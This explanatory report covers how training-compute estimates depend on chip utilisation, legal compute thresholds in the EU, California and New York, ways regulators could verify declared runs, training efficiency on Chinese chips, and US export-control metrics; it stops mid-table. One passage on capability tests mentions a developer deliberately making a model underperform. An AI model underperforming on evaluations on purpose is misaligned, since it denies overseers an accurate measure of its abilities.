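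Unlike the EU, California does not specify how to estimate compute. But its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the calculation is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ definition. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act does not set an estimation method either, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make detailed rules.

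An earlier version of the RAISE Act also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about $70 million for 10²⁶. The earlier version would therefore have excluded some models above the compute threshold.

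| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Estimation method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³, as an indication | model or hardware, 30% margin | in force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | model or hardware, 30% margin | in force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | none | in force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | none | from 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

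Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. A draft by representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as co-sponsor. Its requirements would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had not become law as of early December.

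### How utilisation can decide the outcome

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run could use at most 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Overall utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | yes, three times |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | yes |
| 13% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | borderline |
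| 11% (reported for xAI) | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | no |
| 10% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | no |

The run would exceed the EU threshold in every row, because utilisation would have to fall below 1.3% to bring it under 10²⁵.

This calculation should use the average utilisation over all 90 days, including time lost to failures. For example, an MFU of 14% during training would bring the total above 10²⁶ if training ran without interruption. With an ETTR of 90%, however, overall utilisation is 12.6% and the total is 9.7 × 10²⁵.

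Since the formula multiplies its inputs, their relative errors combine. Suppose an outsider could be wrong by 5% about the number of chips, 10% about the time and 25% about utilisation, and knows the peak exactly. If all three errors go in the same direction, the true compute could be anywhere from 36% below the estimate to 44% above it. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the usual approximation is:

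combined error ≈ √(5² + 10² + 25²) = 27%

Utilisation dominates the result. Even with perfect information about the chips and dates, the error would still be 25%.

Using an H100's sparse or 8-bit peak for an ordinary 16-bit run doubles the compute estimate, unless utilisation was calculated from the same peak. If jobs with different number formats share a GPU, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, though they acknowledge that this may overestimate the total.

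### MFU or HFU?

The EU's definition fits MFU because it does not require providers to count activation recomputation. But the Commission calls its input "GPU utilisation", which is also the name of the monitoring metric that can show 100% while a chip does little arithmetic. A provider that used this metric by mistake could overstate its compute several times over.

HFU would cause a smaller error. If a run recomputes all its activations, HFU is a third higher than MFU, so the excess is a quarter of the reported estimate. This is within the Commission's 30% margin but uses most of it.

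The California and New York laws refer to the operations used to train the model. Read literally, this includes recomputed operations, as HFU does. A run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counted as for MFU, could then reach 1.07 × 10²⁶ with recomputation included and cross the threshold. A developer could argue that only the arithmetic the model requires should count, and neither law settles the question.

When a job crashes and has to repeat training steps, the lost steps raise a similar problem. The chips performed them, but they add nothing to the final model. The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving the lost steps out. They are usually a small share of the total, at around 4.5% of steps for Gemini 2.5.

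Reinforcement learning can make a much larger difference. If a developer generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation adds about 20 FLOP per parameter to the usual 6 for each trained token, so the total is over four times the 6ND estimate. California's definition includes computing for reinforcement learning. The EU counts the generation of private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of it, and the same reasoning would apply to answers generated during reinforcement learning.

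### EngGPT2's calculation

The Italian company Engineering Group published a hardware estimate for its own model. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, which they trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They used up to 512 A100s, each with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s, and calculated the compute for each phase:

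| Phase | GPU-hours | Average MFU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training, on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | varied, well below 10% | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | about 250,000 | | 5.7 × 10²² |

The 6ND formula gives 4.5 × 10²² with 3 billion active parameters, about 21% less. Attention may explain part of the difference.

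Ciarfaglia and colleagues conclude that the model's training compute is well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. This conclusion does not depend on their utilisation, because 250,000 A100-hours at peak throughput would be only 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

EngGPT2's estimated training compute of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP is below the EU's 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, although Ciarfaglia and colleagues describe it as a general-purpose model. At a utilisation of 36% or more, the same GPU-hours would have put it above the threshold.

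The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its two worked examples of hardware estimates. This gives about 10²³ FLOP for an image model trained for 200,000 A100-hours. The estimate would be about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP at EngGPT2's 21%. Few of the published runs described earlier reached 50%, so the Commission's examples probably overstate the compute. The Commission also used these examples, along with six estimates based on 6ND, in deciding where to set the 10²³ threshold.

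### Estimates by outsiders

When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its utilisation, outside researchers have to assume a utilisation figure. *Training Compute Thresholds*, co-written by Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, cites a typical MFU range of 20% to 60% for language models from Sevilla's earlier work. If the true figure lies between those limits, an assumption of 35%, roughly the range's geometric midpoint, would be off by a factor of at most about 1.75.

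Not all training runs reach 35% utilisation. Beam's overall utilisation was 13%, so anyone who knew only the number of chips, their peak throughput and the run's dates, and assumed 35% utilisation, would have estimated 2.7 times the actual compute.

Erben and colleagues report that the model and hardware methods typically agree to within a factor of 2, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. That margin is much wider than the Commission's 30%, but it is narrow enough to tell whether many models exceed a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, estimated at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would still be above the EU threshold and below California's if the true figure were half or double that. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be over both thresholds even if the true figure were half the estimate.

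Both methods could be wrong even when they agree. The researchers could test them only on models whose developers had published enough information, and they note that most developers of recent reasoning models have not said how they divided compute among training stages.

### What a regulator could verify

A regulator may want to check a declared figure or look for an undeclared run. Erben and colleagues review several methods, and the table compares the kinds of evidence involved.

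| Evidence | What a regulator could infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and dates | the most compute a site could have delivered | chips may have been idle or running other jobs |
| Electricity use | roughly how many chips were running and for how long | power changes little with useful arithmetic |
| Parameters, tokens and reported MFU | whether the developer's figures are consistent | the developer supplies all of them |
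| Cloud company records | how many linked chips a customer rented | a customer can split work among companies |
| Test scores | a rough estimate of pre-training compute | better training methods also raise scores |
| Logs kept by the chips | what the chips were used for | the required technology does not exist yet |

Chip counts are most useful for ruling out a large run. A site with fewer than 13,000 H100s cannot reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit training, even at 100% utilisation. For 8-bit training, the limit is about 6,500. A treaty partner could check the chip count without learning anything about the model, although a developer could still reach the threshold by combining several sites.

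Proving that a large run took place is harder. At an MFU of 20% to 60%, the 100,000 chips in the example could have done between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run over the 90 days. But they might have spent that time serving users or training many small models.

Electricity use would not be enough to determine the training compute. At about 650 watts each, the GPUs would use 140 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. But GPUs draw nearly full power even while they wait for data, so electricity use gives a better estimate of chip-hours than of FLOP.

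The simplest check on a declared run is to compare several estimates. The EU can request the inputs to both methods, and the AI Act also requires documentation of the model's energy consumption. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of 10 between the methods as evidence of non-compliance. This test would miss many violations, since a developer could fall below the threshold by reporting a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 9 × 10²⁴, which understates it by a factor of only 3.3. A developer that falsified all its inputs consistently could pass even a strict test.

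Cloud companies could provide evidence independent of the developer. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these companies report the type and size of large customers' workloads, since they already collect much of this information for billing. Renting many chips on a fast network for months would suggest a training run. This approach works less well if the developer owns the cloud company. EU regulators would also need cooperation from other countries, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

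Egan and Heim (2023) proposed finding undeclared runs by having cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters, using company reports, chip sales and satellite images. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. About 101,000 H100s would reach that threshold at their 16-bit peak, or half as many at their 8-bit peak.

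Shavit (2023) went further and proposed building monitoring into the chips. The chips would log their activity, inspectors would regularly examine the logs, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that none went missing. This could reveal both false declarations and hidden training runs, but it would need new technology and the cooperation of governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world.

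Employees can also provide evidence about training compute. The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, and California's law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. An engineer with access to the training logs could expose a false estimate that outside measurements would not reveal.

### Are compute thresholds a good idea?

Erben and colleagues support compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than every model above a fixed level of ability. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and developers can estimate compute before there is a model to test. The thresholds also mainly affect companies that can afford very large training runs.

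Critics, including Hooker (2024), object that compute is a poor guide to risk. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, and small models often outperform larger, older ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its compute. This helps with capable models below the compute threshold only if EU regulators find them by other means. California's definition of a frontier model has no capability-based alternative.

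After training, a model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or generates many answers and selects the best, but this does not add to its training compute. Erben and colleagues consider such use outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers, but would count it when it forms part of the training process. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means that two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

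Fixed thresholds also cover more models as training runs grow. In 2025, Erben and colleagues cited aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2026, a number that could overwhelm regulators. They recommend raising the threshold regularly and favour a permanent expert body to decide when. But if algorithms improved faster than training compute grew, regulators might have to lower the threshold, which could bring many older models under the rules.

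The alternatives to a compute threshold also have problems. A cost threshold would need adjusting because computing gets cheaper by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year, and regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Capability tests more directly measure what regulators care about, but they can be run only after training, and a developer could deliberately make a model underperform. Regulators can at least use a compute threshold to decide which models to test first.

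## Utilisation on Chinese and export-restricted chips

US export rules restrict sales of the fastest AI chips to China. Chinese developers have therefore trained large models on slower versions of NVIDIA's chips and on Chinese accelerators. Some report MFU as high as Meta's for Llama 3. But a Chinese accelerator usually has a much lower peak throughput than an H100, so at the same MFU it does less computation per second.

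### NVIDIA's chips for China

NVIDIA designed the H800 and later the H20 to comply with successive versions of the US export rules. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but less than half its NVLink speed. The H20 has the H100's full NVLink speed and faster memory, but only about 15% of its arithmetic speed.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
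| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| NVLink, both directions (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| FLOP at peak per byte of memory traffic | 290 | 290 | 37 |

The last row suggests that an H20 should reach a high MFU more easily, because its memory can supply data fast enough for its arithmetic units. But even at 100% MFU, it would do only 148 teraFLOP/s.

The H20 suits inference better, which depends mainly on memory when a chip generates few answers at once. By the estimate used earlier for the H100, an H20 would be faster than an H100 when generating up to about 43 answers at once.

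### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model on H800s. In each direction, NVLink could carry about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, and each GPU's network link about 40. The network links were as fast as those in the H100 servers that Fernandez and colleagues tested, so the handicap was confined to traffic inside each server. DeepSeek's engineers took several steps to work around it:

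- They avoided tensor parallelism during training, because it depends most on NVLink.
- They put the 256 experts into eight groups, one per server, and let the router pick experts from at most four servers for each token. A token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs. Without the limit, a token with eight experts could have to cross the network eight times.
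- They overlapped expert exchanges with calculation, using a pipeline schedule called DualPipe.
- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the volume. The results came back in 16 bits, because accuracy suffered otherwise.
- They did much of the matrix multiplication in 8 bits. In earlier tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, this cost less than 0.25% in relative accuracy.

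As in NVIDIA's tests on H100s, communication took up as many as 20 of each GPU's SMs.

The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 per GPU per second. At that rate, 14 trillion tokens take 51 days. A step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds (10%) of pipeline idle time.

DeepSeek reports an MFU of 43.7% if the FLOP count includes attention between all pairs of tokens, and 38.9% if it includes only the pairs the model uses. The 6ND formula with 37 billion active parameters gives about 35%. All three figures are percentages of peak 16-bit throughput, although much of the arithmetic was in 8 bits.

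This is a good result for a mixture-of-experts model, and close to the 41% that Meta reported for Llama 3 405B, which had no expert exchanges to overlap with computation. How much speed DeepSeek lost to the slow links is unknown, because it did not train the same model on H100s. The links also forced its engineers to restrict the model's routing.

The rules may have limited the size of the cluster more than its efficiency. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000.

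### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei's Ascend chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), are the Chinese accelerators with the most published training results. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. Each server holds eight chips, and the links between servers carry 25 gigabytes per second, half the rate in DeepSeek's cluster.

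The first problem was idle time in the pipeline. With eight stages and 16 micro-batches, the standard formula gives an idle share of 30%. An interleaved schedule with six blocks of layers per chip reduced it to 6.8%, and MFU was then about 43%.

Huawei's engineers next wrote kernels that combine matrix multiplication with the data exchange it depends on, so that the two overlap in small pieces. These kernels, an attention kernel for Ascend and other fused operations raised MFU to over 52%. The gain is nine percentage points, or about 21% more speed, although Huawei calls it "9% relative".

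Training on 13.2 trillion tokens took 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so a run on Chinese chips had passed the EU's threshold for systemic risk by early 2025.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 18.9% for Huawei's 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 4,000 Ascend chips before tuning, and 30.0% on about 6,000 afterwards. Total throughput rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, and throughput per chip rose about 1.6-fold.

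Much of the work went into fitting the model to the chip. Ascend chips have high arithmetic speed relative to their memory and network bandwidth, which favours wide layers. Huawei simulated about 10,000 model designs before choosing one. Its engineers also split expert exchanges into a stage between servers and a stage within them, moved some activations to the CPU's memory, and shifted experts between chips to even out the load.

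Neither Pangu report specifies which peak throughput its MFU is based on. Training speed in tokens per second avoids that problem, and the larger Pangu model is similar enough to DeepSeek-V3 for a fair comparison. Both have 61 main layers and 256 routed experts, and both send each token to eight of those experts plus one shared expert. Pangu's Ascend chips each processed about 240 tokens per second, while DeepSeek-V3's H800s each processed about 1,540, over six times as many. The gap in MFU is far smaller, at 30% for Pangu against 39% or 44% for DeepSeek-V3.

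### CloudMatrix 384 and the models of 2026

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, its counterpart to NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips with fast links. It has a 16-bit peak of about 300 petaFLOP/s, compared with a dense peak of 180 petaFLOP/s for an NVL72 with GB200s. Huawei's system therefore has 1.7 times the peak with 5.3 times as many chips.

This works out at about 780 teraFLOP/s for each 910C, which contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon). *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports tests on the same hardware, under the name Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, but uses a peak of about 353 teraFLOP/s per chip, a figure recovered from training logs. It probably counts each die as a chip. Multiplying an MFU by a number of Ascend chips could therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of two, unless the reader knows whether the source counts 910Cs or dies.

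China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). It reports step times from a smaller test on 1,024 NPUs but no MFU. Each step processed 16 texts of 262,144 tokens:

| Change | Step time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pipeline parallelism | 36.4 seconds |
| Dividing parameters within each SuperPoD and copying them across SuperPoDs, without a pipeline | 31.8 seconds |
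| Also letting one chip do the optimiser's work for each matrix, instead of repeating it on several | 28.9 seconds |
| Also calculating some of attention's gradients earlier | 24.5 seconds |

The fastest configuration processed about 167 tokens per NPU per second. With 17 billion active parameters, the 6ND formula gives 17 teraFLOP/s, or 5% of a 353-teraFLOP/s peak. The true utilisation must be higher because the formula leaves out attention, as with Beam's 7.7% on long texts.

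China Telecom also found that background programs on the servers' CPUs were delaying the training program, and that the resulting loss of throughput grew with the size of the cluster. Keeping the two on separate CPU cores, and giving each part of the training program its own cores, raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192.

Small models get low utilisation on Ascend chips, as they do on GPUs. In *TurboGR* (2026), a study of recommendation models on the older Ascend 910B1, MFU was 0.43% for a model with 170,000 parameters and 39.3% for one with 202 million.

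Other reports from 2026 show that Chinese laboratories are using domestic chips for more of their training, but include little information about efficiency. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on local chips. The Shenzhen government says that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This is a weaker test of the hardware than training Pangu Ultra was, because post-training normally needs far less computing than pre-training.

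### RATrain on a Chinese supercomputer

Much slower links and memory affect training on a system built around the MT-3000, a Chinese supercomputer processor. *LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents RATrain, software for training language models on this system. Its unit of hardware is a block of 24 processor cores, which the paper calls a compute cluster. Blocks exchange data at 3.7 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of the speed of DeepSeek's network links. Each block has 20 gigabytes of main memory for training, which it can read at about 30 gigabytes per second.

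RATrain processed 112,791 tokens per second on 1,024 blocks with Llama 2 7B, which has about 6.7 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, that is 4.4 teraFLOP/s per block, or an MFU of about 27% with a peak of 16.2 teraFLOP/s. Lu and colleagues give the peak as 8.1 "TFLOPS", but they must be counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation, because in their kernel tests they equate 5.26 trillion multiply-add operations per second with 65% of peak. The usual convention counts two operations, which doubles the peak and lowers the MFU from 55% to 27%.

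Matrix multiplication alone reached 65% to 68% of peak, so most of the further loss came from other parts of training. Tensor parallelism made steps 20% longer in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model. Memory was too small to keep all the activations, so the blocks had to recompute some of them. RATrain does this recomputation while a block would otherwise be waiting for the pipeline. Without this scheduling, steps took a third longer in a test with a 32-billion-parameter model.

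Weak-scaling efficiency was still 97% from 256 to 1,024 blocks, with each step taking almost 150 seconds. If each block held half the model, exchanging 16-bit gradients would take about 3.6 seconds, or 2.4% of the step, even over such slow links. The drawback is a batch of about 17 million tokens, which may be more than a model this small can learn from efficiently.

Lu and colleagues also trained the model on eight A800s, a version of the A100 for China with slower NVLink. At the best speed they measured, one A800 did as much work as about 28 MT-3000 blocks, though they do not treat this as a strict hardware comparison.

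### Useful work per chip

The table compares the useful work each chip does, calculated as MFU times peak throughput. The Pangu figures use the 353 teraFLOP/s peak from *HyperParallel-FSDP*, although Huawei probably trained those models on older chips with a somewhat different peak.

| Run | Reported by | Chips | MFU | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | Useful teraFLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Reflection | 6,144 GB300s | 21% | 2,250 | 470 |
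| Llama 3 405B | Meta | 16,384 H100s | 41% | 989 | 405 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s | 39–44% | 989 | 385–432 |
| 352-billion-parameter model | ByteDance | 1,440 H800s | 28% | 989 | 276 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 8,192 Ascends | 52% | 353, assumed | 184 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% | 353, assumed | 61–106 |
| Llama 2 7B with RATrain | Beihang University | 1,024 MT-3000 blocks | 27%, calculated | 16.2 | 4.4 |

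Pangu Ultra has the highest MFU in the table and Beam the lowest, yet each of Beam's GPUs did about 2.6 times as much useful work per second as an Ascend chip. A GB300 would match Pangu Ultra's 184 teraFLOP/s per chip at an MFU of 8%. Uncertainty about the Ascend chip's peak is unlikely to change which chip did more work, since at Pangu Ultra's MFU the peak would have to be about 900 teraFLOP/s to match Beam's output per GPU.

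A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this usually means more frequent failures. Matching the output of Beam's 6,144 GPUs would take about 15,700 Ascend chips at Pangu Ultra's rate, assuming that MFU did not fall on a cluster nearly twice the size of Huawei's.

The range for Pangu Ultra MoE reflects a mismatch in the published figures. An MFU of 30% and a peak of 353 teraFLOP/s imply 106 teraFLOP/s per chip, or about 440 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek-V3, a slightly smaller model, needs 250 billion FLOP per token with sequences of 4,096 tokens. If Pangu Ultra MoE needed the same, each Ascend chip would have achieved only 61 teraFLOP/s. Huawei may have trained on longer sequences, counted more FLOP for attention or calculated MFU from a lower peak.

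### Failed runs and missing measurements

The Pangu figures come from the company that makes the chips, and the Xing4 figures come from a state-owned company that presents its work as support for the domestic chip industry. An outside group could check these figures by training an open model on Ascend chips and publishing the step times, the FLOP count and the chips' peak throughput.

Data on failures are even scarcer. Huawei gives no ETTR for either Pangu Ultra's 52% or Pangu Ultra MoE's 30%. At 184 teraFLOP/s per chip, Pangu Ultra would have needed about 82 days without interruption, but Huawei does not give the actual duration, so the time lost cannot be calculated. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports 98.48% availability on tens of thousands of chips, but it calls them only "accelerators", so the figure cannot count as evidence about Chinese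 hardware.

Developers also have little reason to publish runs that failed. The best-known failure became public through the Financial Times, which reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. Feng (2026) similarly writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded with inference but are struggling with training. If such failures are common, the published MFU figures describe how Ascend chips perform only when training works and don't reflect how often it fails.

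MFU also leaves out the cost of electricity and engineering. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as an NVL72. Since it has 1.7 times the peak compute, it would use more than twice as much energy per FLOP at the same MFU. Huawei had to write its own kernels, exchange methods and simulator to reach its results, but it does not say how many people worked on them or for how long.

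The Ascend results above come from the 910 series, and newer chips may give different results. Huawei began offering clusters of its Ascend 950 to customers outside China on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to try again to train a model on Ascend chips, this time V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Computing power remains scarce for now. In December 2026, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

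## Export controls and estimates of usable computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips companies may sell to China. Most of its limits apply to peak throughput. A cluster at 40% utilisation trains a model twice as fast as an identical cluster at 20%, but both count the same under the export rules. Assessing what the controls achieve therefore requires a utilisation figure as well as a chip count.

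### Total processing performance

The main measure in the rules is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-add operations a chip can do per second at its peak, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chipmakers do, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the peak throughput in teraFLOP/s. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. For an H100 with 16-bit numbers:

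TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

With 8-bit numbers the peak doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is almost the same. BIS uses the dense peak rather than the doubled figures that assume sparsity.

If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU scores 64,000 with 16-bit numbers and 140,000 with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. The higher score is nearly nine times that of an H100, although Rubin's 16-bit peak is only four times as high.

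| Chip | 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100, H800 and H200 | 989 | 15,824 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 140,000 |

### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A chipmaker could cut an H100 into four small chips with a TPP of 3,956 each, and a customer could buy four times as many. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023:

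performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. An H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. Each quarter-size chip would have the same density, because its TPP and area shrink in proportion.

The rules restrict data-centre chips in two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
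|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The quarter-size chips would fall into the upper tier because of their density. Chips a tenth the size of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside both tiers, but a customer would have to connect ten times as many of them.

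Chip designers can build to just under the export-control limits, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Its total processing performance is 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. If its die is the same size as the H100's, its performance density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2.

### From the 2022 rule to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its limits on AI chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives China's military modernisation and human rights abuses as the reasons. The rule covered chips that reached 4,800 on a forerunner of total processing performance (TPP) and also had links that, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), carried at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, counting both directions.

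The export controls covered only chips that reached the thresholds for both arithmetic speed and chip-to-chip transfer speed, so NVIDIA could keep the H100's full arithmetic speed in the H800 and cut only its NVLink speed, to 400 gigabytes per second.

The 2023 rule closed this route by dropping the link-speed condition, as the National Law Review notes. The H800 and the similar A800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so removing the condition was enough to restrict them. In the official document, BIS writes in reply to a comment that it is keeping the link-speed parameter, but the new entry for advanced chips contains none. A link-speed test remains only in an entry for less sensitive chips.

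BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries from which dealers might pass chips on to China. In December 2024 it began to control high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because of the chip's memory and link speeds.

The most ambitious scheme was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in January. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with a cap on the total for each country outside a small group of close allies. For most countries the cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient were exempt, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, or four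 fifths the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

In a page of questions and answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was concerned about the spread of the most advanced models and the "largest clusters". The same rule restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Whether a country could train such a model with its whole allocation would have depended on utilisation. In 90 days, 50,000 H100s could perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation but only 7.7 × 10²⁵ at 20%. They would reach the 10²⁶ threshold at 26% utilisation, which is well within the range of published figures.

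The country totals never took effect in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

### The rules in December 2026

The 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence, but BIS has relaxed its policy on some of them. Until January 2026 it normally refused applications to sell upper-tier chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), it now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, qualifies, but the GB200 and Rubin do not.

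The conditions require the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any US order. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. For each product, the exporter can ship to China no more than half the TPP it has shipped to US customers. A chip designed only for China, as the H800 was, would have no US sales, so its quota would be zero.

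This relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still normally refuses licences for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. It confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sales to these operations need a licence, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap in the rules. If there was one, Chinese companies may have been able to buy NVIDIA's Blackwell chips abroad without a licence for about 18 months.

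A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned buyers. It also restricted renting chips to Chinese companies.

| Activity | Treatment in December 2026 |
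|---|---|
| Exporting an H200 from the US to China | licence, decided case by case |
| Exporting a GB200 or Rubin to China | licence, normally refused |
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch | licence, normally refused |
| Supplying chips to a data centre that rents out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | licence |
| Exceeding a country's total | no limit, as BIS has withdrawn the totals |

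### What peak throughput leaves out

BIS counts peak throughput because it can check a chip's specification before export, whereas utilisation depends on what the buyer does afterwards. It replaced the formula in its 2022 rule with TPP because exporters complained that the rule counted "operations" without defining them.

But four other properties help determine how much work a cluster does.

| Property | Effect on a cluster | Treatment in US rules |
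|---|---|---|
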